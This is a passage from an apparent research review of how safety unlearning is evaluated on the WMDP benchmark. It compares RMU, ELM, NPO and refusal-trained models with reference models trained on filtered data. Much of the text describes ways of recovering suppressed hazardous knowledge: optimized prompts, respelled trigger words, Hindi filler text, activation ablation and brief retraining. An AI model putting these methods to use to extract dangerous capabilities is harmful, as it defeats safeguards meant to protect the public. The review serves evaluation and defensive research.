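*Deep Ignorance* also provides the best available reference for how models score on WMDP when they were never trained on the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, once on ordinary data and several times on data with the relevant biology filtered out. They built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from papers in the biology forget set. Their strong filter drops every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training. Their weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it drops a flagged document only if a classifier also marks it as hazardous.

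The team tested these models on ordinary multiple choice and on a format they call cloze, which leaves the options out of the prompt and uses a version of the text score. They used OpenAI's o3 to identify questions that make no sense without their options and removed those 197, leaving 1,076.

All figures in the table are percentages, and guessing would score 25 in every column.

| Training data | All biology questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 harder questions | Cloze version | MMLU |
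|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The strong filter's scores on the two subsets average to 39.3 percent, not 39.9, so one of its figures must be slightly off. The difference is too small to matter here.

The filtered models score nine or ten points higher on the full set than Zephyr does after RMU. If a model can get 40 percent without having read the hazardous papers, Zephyr's 31 percent is not evidence that some of their content survived. All of Zephyr's remaining margin above chance could come from the shortcut questions. If it were guessing on the harder 868, it would need to get about 44 percent of the shortcut questions right to reach its overall score, and the filtered models scored higher than that on them.

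Filtering lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one, but by only about nine points on the harder questions. Picking the longest option requires no knowledge of virology, so filtering should have had little effect on how well that shortcut works. The large drop suggests that many shortcuts depend on knowing something about the subject. Leaving out the 405 questions therefore also discards some evidence of what a model knows.

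On the cloze version, both filtered models score within the margin of error of guessing. They stay well above chance on the harder multiple-choice questions, probably because they can use ordinary biology to rule out some of the options. Cloze scores near 25 percent are therefore easier to interpret as ignorance, but the format is not very sensitive. The unfiltered model gets only 36 percent, so a model that kept a fifth of its 11-point lead over chance would score about 27 percent, which is hard to tell apart from guessing.

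The filtered models might also have done badly because filtering removed examples of multiple-choice tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that matched the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the harder questions, and the gap between them stayed the same, which makes this explanation unlikely.

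Two other experiments suggest that a multiple-choice score can rise without a matching gain in hazardous knowledge. In one, O'Brien and colleagues used 32 practice questions to find changes to the models' activations that made correct answers more likely. The changes worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in multiple choice, but not in cloze. The team suspects the models had picked up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

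In the other experiment, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology forget set with false information, then mixed the result into the training data of filtered models. They expected this to lower the models' scores, but it often raised them. They tentatively suggest that biology-like text made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. If so, some of the accuracy that unlearned models regain after further training on biology may also come from exploiting such clues.

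The team also tried circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. It lowered the unfiltered model's score slightly more than filtering did on the harder multiple-choice questions, but slightly less on the cloze version. The model with circuit breaking had been trained on the hazardous material, so its lower multiple-choice score can't mean that it had learned less of it than the filtered models had. Scrambling must also have interfered with the guesswork and ordinary biology that the filtered models could still use.

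### Can these models stand in for Zephyr or Llama?

The filtered models give only a rough estimate of how a model without hazardous knowledge would score. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, just enough for the unfiltered one to pass 50 percent on the biology questions, and did not turn them into chat models. The unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent, against 63.7 percent for the base Zephyr-7B, and its MMLU score was 13 points lower. A stronger model that had never read the hazardous papers would know more general biology and would probably be better at eliminating options, so it should score above 40 percent.

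The filtered models kept between 54 and 58 percent of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. If the same were true of Zephyr, a version never trained on the filtered-out material would score about 46 or 47 percent. A similar version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which starts at about 71 percent, would score around 50. These estimates are crude because general biology may make up a different share of what each model knows.

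The filters also removed some harmless text and probably missed some hazardous text. The blocklist includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "viral evolution", and in a test on labeled papers, about four in ten of those it flagged were harmless. If the filters had removed only the hazardous papers, the models would have learned more and scored higher. The blocklist also missed about 2 percent of the hazardous papers in that test, and web pages or lecture notes could contain the same facts in plainer words. Any hazardous text that got through would make the filtered models' scores too high to represent a model that was never trained on such text.

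These errors would have to be very large to lower the estimate for Zephyr from 46 percent to 31 percent. RMU has probably pushed Zephyr's score well below what ignorance of the hazardous papers alone would produce. This fits Zephyr's losses on MMLU, where its virology score fell to chance. A low score still doesn't show that the hazardous facts are gone.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tries to make the two kinds of model more comparable. It trains Zephyr-7B to imitate a Deep Ignorance model on prompts from the biology forget set, then compares the result with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on cloze questions. These two models have the same size and general training, but the new one is not a reference model that was never trained on the hazardous material, because it starts from Zephyr's weights and whatever knowledge they contain.

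### Harmless questions about cybersecurity

*Deep Ignorance* covers only biology, so it has no comparable set of filtered models for cybersecurity. Easley and Farquhar instead reviewed a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions.

An unlearned model should still be able to answer such questions. Gemma 2 9B, the model they were working with, got 58 percent on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. They assume that an ideal unlearned model would keep that accuracy on the harmless questions and guess on the other 108:

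(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = (27 + 11.6) / 128 ≈ 0.30

So a model with no hazardous knowledge should score about 30 percent. Easley and Farquhar consider this estimate conservative, because the harmless questions tend to be basic and Gemma probably gets more than 58 percent of them right. If it got all 20 right, the expected score would be 47 / 128, or about 37 percent, which is also what Gemma scored after LIRA, their own unlearning method.

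Calling 30 percent a floor is a little misleading, since a model that also loses harmless knowledge can score lower. The sample is also small, so the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 23 percent. That range puts the floor between about 28 and 33 percent, even if Gemma's accuracy on those questions is exactly 58 percent.

People may also disagree about which questions are harmless. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote questions about precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous information. A basic command that every system administrator needs to know can also be a precursor to an attack.

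Zephyr-7B started at 44 percent on cybersecurity, so the same calculation gives a floor of 28.0 percent. After RMU, it scored 28.2 percent. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, rather than because RMU removed nearly all the hazardous knowledge and left the harmless knowledge intact. RMU also lowered Zephyr's score on MMLU's computer security questions by 20 points, so the model may well miss some harmless WMDP questions it used to get right and still answer some hazardous ones correctly.

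Easley and Farquhar's results for RMU on Gemma are ambiguous in the same way. RMU lowered the model's score to about 34 percent. The model would get this score if it answered 83 percent of the harmless questions correctly and guessed on the others, or if it answered 58 percent of the harmless questions and 30 percent of the others correctly. Only separate scores for the two groups could distinguish these cases.

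Some of the cybersecurity questions also contain clues to the answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* compared option lengths in an experiment that retrained the model rather than rewording the questions. After unlearning, the team trained the model on other facts from the same field to see whether accuracy on the test questions recovered. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy recovered and in one of the other seven. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

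The wording of some questions also hints at the answer. In one of the two questions where accuracy recovered most, the name of a software setting is an abbreviation of the correct answer. The team had already dropped questions with long answers or with options such as "All of the above", so basic cleanup of the benchmark does not remove every clue.

### How much of the test does the forget set cover?

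Unlearning on WMDP relies on the assumption that removing the content of the forget set will also remove the knowledge that the questions test. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked this by searching the forget set for words of seven or more letters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

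Even these matches can be accidental. The team read the first five cybersecurity questions with a match and found only one where the forget set contained relevant information. In another, the answer mentions a special character in a password, but the matching passage uses the word "specially" in a discussion of phone memory. A third question asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than recall from a text.

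From this, Hu, Rostami and colleagues estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions from the forget set. Applying their one-in-five rate to 46.1 percent gives 9 percent, slightly below that range. Five questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure could be close to zero or as high as a third. The word search can also miss overlap, because many technical terms and abbreviations have fewer than seven letters.

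The team did not inspect the biology matches in the same way. Some of them must be accidental too, since a long word from an answer will often appear somewhere in 24,000 papers. But the overlap is more likely to be real for biology, because the forget set includes the papers that Li and colleagues used to write the questions.

If the estimate for cybersecurity is even roughly right, a Zephyr that had never been trained on the forget set would score almost as well as the base model. It would lose 15 percent of the base model's 19-point margin above chance, or about three points. SHRED, an unlearning method that targets the specific content of the forget set, lowered the score by only three to five points. RMU lowered it by 16, so most of its effect must have come from disrupting the model's handling of the subject as a whole. Hu, Rostami and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

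A reference model never trained on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge therefore needs training data that leaves out much more than the forget set. The biology filters in *Deep Ignorance* do something similar by removing any document, from any source, that uses enough of the relevant vocabulary.

### What small gains after rewording can show

Suppose a model knows nothing about the subject, always gets shortcut questions right, and guesses on the others. If s is the share of shortcut questions, then

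score = s + (1 − s) × 25%

To score 30 percent, the model needs s = 5 / 75, or one question in fifteen, which is about 85 of the 1,273 biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 such questions, which would raise the model's score to 49 percent. A less skilled test-taker could reach 30 percent by picking the longest option on about a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest.

Even fewer shortcuts could explain small gains after rewording. For RMU on biology, the best prompt raised the credited score by 2.5 points. A model could gain that much by spotting the answers to about 42 questions it had previously guessed on, roughly a tenth of the known shortcut questions. The model got about 31 percent of the newly answered questions right. It could also have reached that rate by picking the longest option on three in ten of those questions.

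RMU's four-point gain on cybersecurity seemed more likely to be real, but better answers to harmless questions could explain all of it. If those questions make up about 16 percent of the test, a model that went from guessing on them to getting half right would gain four points. The worked examples in the prompt might have helped the model do this without restoring any knowledge of how to attack a computer.

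Llama's credited biology score after LLMU rose to 43 percent when the questions were in Hindi. The rise is evidence that LLMU had suppressed abilities the model retained. But the recovered answers could all come from ordinary biology knowledge and clues in the options, because a Llama that had never read the hazardous papers might score 50 percent in English.

The result for ELM is much harder to explain this way. With Hindi filler, Zephyr's letter score rose to 57 percent, about ten points above the estimate for a never-trained Zephyr. That is also higher than the 49 percent that the 405 shortcut questions could produce, and slightly higher than the score Llama 3.3, a model ten times the size, got from the options alone. At least some of the recovered score probably reflects knowledge that ELM was supposed to remove.

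## If rewording does not bring the knowledge back, is it gone?

The knowledge is not necessarily gone, and after RMU most of it remains. Ordinary rewording hardly raises an RMU model's score, but a little further training on unrelated text raises it almost to its old level. Doshi and Stickland trained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, and its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose to 65.7 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for the base model. Ordinary web pages could hardly have taught the model so much specialized biology, so its weights must still have held much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. The case is less clear for models unlearned with NPO, which recover less in most tests.

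People who say that a model has forgotten something may mean that it doesn't answer the standard question, that no question gets the answer out of it, or that its weights no longer contain the answer. A WMDP score near chance is evidence only about the standard question. If several dozen rewordings also fail, another might still work, and a single success would disprove the claim that no question does. Even if every possible question failed, the weights could still contain the answer.

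### What removal from the weights would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine a world where the answer is 1949 and the training texts agree. A model trained there would end up with slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights from the two worlds no longer differ in any predictable way afterwards. In symbols,

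I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer to someone who can study them in full.

By this definition, a model that reliably avoids saying 1948 has not forgotten the date, because avoiding it reveals the date. The definition also works only for facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge. A model can answer some WMDP questions using general biology, so it could still answer them even after perfect unlearning.

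Nobody can retrain a model in a world with different facts, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests.

### Why RMU and ELM may react differently to rewording

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examined how Zephyr-7B processed one biology question after RMU, using the activations at layer 7, the last layer that RMU had changed. Tokens before the first technical term from the forget topic had activations that differed clearly from one another, as they did in the base model. From that term to the end of the question, nearly all the activations pointed in almost the same direction.

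The same thing happens while the model writes. When Łucki and colleagues asked the model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer", and was soon writing nonsense. They suspect a feedback loop, in which each word on the topic adds to the disturbance and makes the next words worse.

This would explain why most rewordings fail. The answer letter comes last, so one trigger word anywhere in the question or the four options is enough to spoil it. Filler text in front of the question doesn't help, because the trigger still comes after it. Translation replaces the trigger words, but the model may recognize the topic in another language too. In informal chats with the RMU model, Łucki and colleagues also had little success paraphrasing to avoid the keywords or translating the prompt.

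The explanation is still a hypothesis. Dang and colleagues write that it is poorly understood why RMU works. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* concludes that unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than erase it, but its main evidence is that words from the forget set spoil answers to harmless questions. This shows that these words act as triggers, but not that the model retains the hazardous knowledge.

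If particular words trigger the scrambling, disguising them should bring the answers back. Łucki and colleagues tested this by changing the spelling of the WMDP questions. Changes at regular intervals made no significant difference. When the researchers changed only the words that triggered the scrambling, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the base model on the same altered questions. They had picked the kinds of change that affected the base model least, so the small gap should mostly reflect a rise in the RMU model's score. The altered questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B by up to 29 percent, although the researchers had not designed them for that model.

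Some wordings get answers out of an RMU model, even though poems, translations and plain paraphrases don't. Finding those wordings required access to the model's activations, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

An early search for such wordings failed, but that may not mean the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts against Yi-34B after CUT, the earlier version of RMU, using one question from each of the two subjects. The search succeeded against the base model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU makes it harder for this kind of search to identify which prompt changes would help. Łucki and colleagues found that an RMU model kept producing nonsense even when given the start of a correct answer. A search for prompts that make the model begin with a promising phrase would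 therefore fail whether or not the model had the knowledge.

ELM seems to depend more on context, which could explain why Hindi filler gets around it. Nobody has tested this directly, but Łucki and colleagues found something similar in a model they had trained on chat-formatted text to refuse hazardous questions. It scored 28.7 percent on the biology questions with the chat formatting and 46.8 percent without it, so part of the suppression depended on a few formatting marks.

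### What probes can read

Jang and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of three versions of Zephyr-7B (the base model, the RMU model and the ELM model) to predict the correct option from the model's activations. On the RMU model, the probes found almost nothing at any layer, with or without Hindi filler. On the ELM model, they recovered the answers once the filler was added, consistent with the sharp rise in that model's letter score.

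Jang and colleagues conclude that ELM suppresses knowledge at the output level, whereas RMU removes it more robustly. Neither conclusion quite follows. If ELM acted only on the output, the probes should also have found the answers in earlier layers on the original questions, which had no filler. The probe results are therefore consistent with the letter scores, which suggested that the filler changes the answer the model computes.

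A probe can miss knowledge that an RMU model still has, because the probe reads activations and the knowledge is stored in weights. If a model has scrambled its activations for a question about the largest planet by layer 7, a probe on the later layers will find no trace of Jupiter, even if the weights of those layers still link Jupiter to the largest planet. Deeb and Roger also note that probes fail on RMU models that other methods can still get to answer.

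Łucki and colleagues used a related technique, the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer directly into scores for the four answer letters. At the best layer, its accuracy was 66.2 percent for the base model, 31.8 percent after RMU, 38.6 percent after NPO, and 48.2 percent after DPO, which trains the model to refuse. So the DPO model still computes many of the answers before refusing to give them, while the RMU model does not. This difference in how the two models process a question doesn't settle what their weights contain.

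### What comes back after brief further training

Łucki and colleagues also tried several ways to restore the lost accuracy. The table gives biology letter scores in percent. The base model scored 64.4.

| What the team did | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Put one optimized passage before every question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Switched off a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
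| Removed one component from each layer's activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Trained the model on five forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Trained the model on ten texts from the biology retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Five forget-set texts restored 94 percent of what RMU had removed. The model answered more than 400 additional questions correctly, far more than five papers could plausibly contain answers to. Ten texts from the retain set, which is meant to hold only biology worth keeping, did almost as well. Li and colleagues had seen an early sign of this when closely related texts tended to undo their unlearning.

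Doshi and Stickland's web text was further from the subject, and it worked on both of their methods and both of their models:

| Model | Biology, base | Biology, unlearned then trained on web text | Cybersecurity, base | Cybersecurity, unlearned then trained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 65.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 66.2 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 72.0 | 46.6 | 46.8 |
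| Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 72.7 | 46.6 | 47.1 |

They trained for 1,000 steps, but a tenth of that was usually enough.

A recovered score can reflect general biology knowledge and clues in the answer options as well as hazardous knowledge. But judging by the models trained on filtered data, a Zephyr that had never read the hazardous papers would probably score about 46 or 47 percent. The retrained RMU model scored almost 20 points higher than that, so some of the difference must come from material that RMU was meant to remove.

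The cybersecurity results don't support the same conclusion, because the forget set seems to cover few of the cybersecurity questions. The recovery shows that RMU and LLMU had suppressed a wider skill, but it gives little evidence of what happened to the contents of the forget set.

NPO is harder to judge because most of its results in the first table lie between 40 and 53 percent, which a model without the hazardous knowledge might also reach. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning with NPO, although their NPO model also lost six points on MMLU. After training on 1,000 retain-set texts, all three models recovered fully. A thousand biology texts could teach a model something new, but probably not enough to explain a full recovery.

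Hu and colleagues found that further training on public medical articles could also lead an unlearned model to write harmful answers again.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment in which the retraining material should reveal nothing about the test. They applied unlearning to a collection of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

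Many WMDP questions overlap, so Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions built on a common template, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They used GPT-4o to turn each one into plain statements for the unlearning step, so the forget set covered exactly the facts they tested. They did the same with MMLU questions and with a set of questions about the years of twentieth-century events. They used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing.

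Their measure of success is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Llama-3-8B had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent on all three sets, whether the unlearning method was RMU, gradient difference, or training on wrong answers. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released.

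The recovery rate is a little inflated because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scores 65 percent, a model that only guesses still gets a recovery rate of 38 percent, and a rate of 88 percent means that about four fifths of the margin above chance came back. On the questions about years, retraining recovered the unlearned facts even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent.

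They also used random birthdays for invented people to check the test for false positives and false negatives. When a model that had never seen the birthdays was retrained on some of them, its accuracy on the rest rose to 31.2 percent at most, so the method creates very little apparent knowledge. They then taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers and hid them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining brought it back to 83 percent.

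When Deeb and Roger unlearned the invented birthdays in the ordinary way, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers surprisingly had rates below 35 percent, about what a model without the knowledge would get. The years of historical events were recovered, though they are nearly as independent of each other as the birthdays, so the low rates may not be explained by a model storing each birthday separately, which would make it easier to remove. Deeb and Roger guess that knowledge added by a short extra round of training is superficial and easy to undo. If so, tests on invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning methods look better than they are.

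An earlier version of the birthday set contained a few duplicate names by mistake, which was enough to reverse the result. With that version, retraining recovered the facts after every unlearning method.

The test can also miss knowledge that is still in the model. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it survived.

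### Could the tests have supplied the answers?

Feng and colleagues doubt that attacks like these show what a model retained, because the attack may give the model the answers or teach it to exploit patterns in the questions.

Their main example is the optimized passage that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9 percent. It has 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry

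100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Specifying the right option for 55 percent of about 1,300 questions therefore takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The passage is just long enough to hold the answers, so Feng and colleagues argue that it might have supplied them.

The second figure is too high. A model that read 490 answers from the passage and guessed the rest would also reach 53.9 percent, and 490 answers take only 980 bits. An ideal code that allowed some errors would need about 350 bits. On capacity alone, the objection is stronger than Feng and colleagues suggest.

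But capacity alone can't show that a test is contaminated, because a hundred random tokens also have a capacity of 1,500 bits and contain no biology. It can only rule out contamination, when a prompt is too short to hold the answers. The weight changes from even brief further training can hold far more than 1,500 bits, so treating capacity as evidence of contamination would cast doubt on every retraining experiment, whatever the training text.

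The information available to the search matters more. Łucki and colleagues optimized their passage on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also pushed the RMU model's activations towards those of the base model, which may have provided a little more information, but only about those six questions. It had no access to the answers to the other 1,267. Choosing the best of two dozen such passages by their scores on the full test would add fewer than five bits.

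Twelve bits could still be enough to point a model towards a very short rule such as "pick the longest option", which by itself scores more than 40 percent on the biology questions. The passage may also have restored general biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed. The score of 53.9 percent is only about seven points above the rough estimate for a Zephyr without the hazardous knowledge, so it is poor evidence that such knowledge remained.

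To support their suspicion, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorized the answers. They then used seven questions to optimize a passage on that model and gave the passage to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The original model had never gone through unlearning, so the passage may have helped it use biology it already knew or exploit clues in the options. A passage optimized on only seven questions is also unlikely to have carried hundreds of answers. The experiment shows that a prompt can raise a score considerably without undoing any unlearning, but not that the prompt supplies the answers.

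Their evidence about regularities in the questions is more convincing. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on questions about the other authors, whom it had never encountered, so it must have learned something about how the questions are written. The same could happen when Deeb and Roger retrain a model on 628 WMDP questions and test it on the rest. Retraining the original model in the same way doesn't rule this out, because a model that had lost the knowledge could learn these regularities too. Deeb and Roger's questions about years are safer, since every option is a year and its length doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

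Neither objection applies much to the results from web text. That text does not deliberately include the WMDP questions or focus on their subject, so it would be a poor way to teach a model the answers or the test's shortcuts. The results from the ten retain-set texts are nearly as good as evidence. Feng and colleagues attribute the score of 62.4 percent to five retain-set texts, but Łucki and colleagues got it from five forget-set texts. The error matters little because the retain-set texts raised accuracy to 61.6 percent.

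Disguising the trigger words also gives sound evidence that the knowledge remains, because the team chose the alterations based on the scrambling they prevented, not on the answers they produced. ELM's recovery with Hindi filler is sound evidence too, because every question used the same placeholder passage.

The remaining objection concerns the letter score. Retraining improved the text score much less after NPO, so the accuracy that NPO models recover may come more from choosing letters than from knowing biology.

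### Unlearning or robust refusal?

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, attribute RMU's effect to two mechanisms. The first floods the model's activations with "junk" when the topic is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and much of its knowledge, so they inferred that a second, deeper mechanism kept the rest inaccessible. Łucki and colleagues report 54.2 percent accuracy with this approach. Their own version, which treated each layer separately, reached 64.7 percent, slightly above the base model, so there is little left for a deeper mechanism to explain.

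One of RMU's developers replied that the team had mainly been thinking of closed models, where a company lets customers train a model through its interface and applies unlearning before the model goes back into use. The developer was unsure whether to call RMU unlearning or a robust kind of refusal, and suggested that "circuit breaking", the name of a later method based on RMU, might be a better description. Another team member pointed out that their paper had acknowledged the weakness, and Li and colleagues do write there that their method doesn't prevent relearning in models whose weights are public.

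One of the note's authors distinguished refusal from unlearning differently. In this view, refusal works like a classifier placed in front of an intact ability, so a prompt that fools the classifier gets the full ability back, while unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the ability itself. RMU fits neither description well. It disrupts the model's processing of the question, and the logit lens finds far fewer answers in the RMU model's layers than in the refusing model's. But the disruption depends on the model recognizing certain words, as a classifier would, and the ability returns when the model fails to recognize them.

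RMU is also no more robust to further training than refusal training is. Training on ten retain-set texts undid 92 percent of RMU's effect, compared with 80 percent for refusal training. Any advantage RMU has over refusal training applies to people who can only send prompts. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the questions that Łucki and colleagues disguised using one open model also worked on another.

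## What should an evaluation report besides the multiple-choice score?

An evaluation should also report how the base and unlearned models do on the same questions in other formats, how often they answer at all, and how a model that never had the knowledge would score. It should test harmless questions in the same formats and give an error estimate for any gain from rewording. Some recent papers on new unlearning methods report only multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, with MMLU as a check on general ability.

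### What recent papers report

*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to be uncertain about forgotten topics, then replaces its answer with a refusal when the uncertainty is high. For WMDP, the paper reports only Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions and its MMLU score, which don't show how often the model would refuse a WMDP question. It tests French translations, jailbreak prompts (instructions meant to get around a model's restrictions) and retraining only on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark made from books and news articles.

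In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) use a small language model to write and revise loss functions for unlearning. For WMDP, they report one minus the biology accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with its MMLU score, without error estimates. Their best loss function gives 0.75, which is what guessing would produce. When they retrained the model on a fifth of the forget set, the score stayed nearly flat for about 800 steps, and they concluded that the model had forgotten more thoroughly than NPO models. That may be true, but they tracked the retraining with the same multiple-choice score, and a model that always chose the same letter would also score about 0.75.

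*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, a method that unlearns without changing the model's weights. It compares each input with stored clusters of forget-set texts and changes the model's activations if the input is similar enough to one of them. Otherwise, the original model answers. In the WMDP experiment, the paper reports only accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, which fell from 43.1 to 26.5 percent on Zephyr-7B, and accuracy on MMLU, which fell by less than a point.

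Rewording is the obvious test for this design, because any version of a question that falls below the similarity threshold goes to the base model. In a similar test on TOFU, seven kinds of jailbreak prompt lowered the share of forget-set questions that triggered the method from 86 to 74 percent, but there is no such result for WMDP.

Three papers are too few to show how common this practice is, but two of them include stricter tests on other benchmarks, so the researchers clearly know how to run them. The amount of training required explains part of the difference. For TOFU, a reference model that never saw the data to be forgotten needs only a short round of training that leaves out some invented authors, while one for WMDP must be trained from scratch. But rewording a question or removing its options takes little work on either benchmark.

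Gu and colleagues put the WMDP biology questions to each model in open form, recorded its answers, and then asked again. An RMU model refused or admitted uncertainty on about 1 percent of the questions. Further training to say "I don't know" raised the rate to 63 percent, and their own method, ReVa, had a similar rate on the first attempt, 61 percent. The two methods would have looked equally good if each question had been asked only once, but the model refused both times on only 26 percent of the questions after the "I don't know" training and on 45 percent with ReVa.

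### A table of leakage by format

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers testing unlearned models set and disclose a limit on how much information a test can add to the model, because a long optimized prompt or further training might supply the answers. They also recommend publishing a "cross-format leakage matrix", which shows what information can be extracted from the model in each format. Their third recommendation is to use memorization tests as a demanding check. If a short prompt still makes the model reproduce a long text it was meant to forget, unlearning has failed, but failing to find such a prompt proves little.

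The matrix is most relevant to rewording. Feng and colleagues give their three-way comparison of answer formats as an example, but it counts successes with optimized strings rather than ordinary accuracy. A simpler matrix would have a row for each form of question and a column for each way of reading the answer.

The table below is such a matrix for RMU on Zephyr-7B, using biology results from Li and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues. Each cell lists results for the base model, the unlearned model and the never-trained reference, in that order. Figures are percentages except in the last column. A dash marks a figure missing from all four sources, and parentheses mark results from O'Brien and colleagues' models, which are not versions of Zephyr.

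| Form of question | Letter score | Output score | Text score | Judge's mark, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 / 31.2 / (39.9) | 66.5 / 14.3 / – | – / – / – | – / – / – |
| Reworded | – / 27.4 to 33.4 / – | – / 9.4 to 19.3 / – | – / – / – | – / – / – |
| Cloze | not possible | not possible | (36.3) / – / (24.4) | – / – / – |
| Open | not possible | not possible | – / – / – | 5.9 / 1.9 / – |

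Only 11 of the 36 possible entries have a figure. One cell has all three, and its third figure comes from a different model.

Comparing scores from different models can mislead. In the first cell, Zephyr after RMU scores about nine points below a model that never had the knowledge, but that reference model is weaker than Zephyr, and a Zephyr that never had the knowledge would probably score higher than 39.9. The question sets also differ. The cloze figures cover 1,076 questions, while the judge's marks cover 70, of which 30 are about cybersecurity. It is reasonable to compare the base and unlearned models within the open cell, but not to compare the drop there with the drop in the letter score.

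The most useful missing figures are the base model's scores on the reworded questions. Without them, low scores on the translations are hard to interpret. Getting them would take one run of the base model for each rewording and no new training.

The reworded row should also list each rewording separately rather than give only their average, because someone looking for a way around the unlearning needs only one prompt that works. In Jang and colleagues' main ELM results, the average letter score across the 17 altered versions is 32.8 percent, less than three points above the score on the unaltered questions. But one of those versions, the Hindi filler, raised the score to 57.1 percent.

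### How large must a gain be?

A score on a limited number of questions is only an estimate of how the model would do on similar ones. For a model with accuracy p on n questions,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 30 percent on the 1,273 biology questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27.5 to 32.5 percent.

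The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the questions as independent. When Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions, only about a quarter of the biology and cybersecurity questions were left. If each group of similar questions counted as one question, the standard error would roughly double.

Even the smaller figure undermines some rankings. The seven methods that Yang and colleagues compare have biology scores between 25.5 and 27.4 percent, a difference of about 25 questions. The paper gives error figures of 1.3 to 1.7 points, but these measure variation across three training runs and don't include the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions.

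Turani and colleagues likewise treat GUARD-IT's 26.5 percent on cybersecurity as an improvement over RMU's 28.2. The gap of 1.7 points, about 34 of the 1,987 questions, could easily be chance. Its standard error would be about 1.4 points if the two scores came from separate sets of questions.

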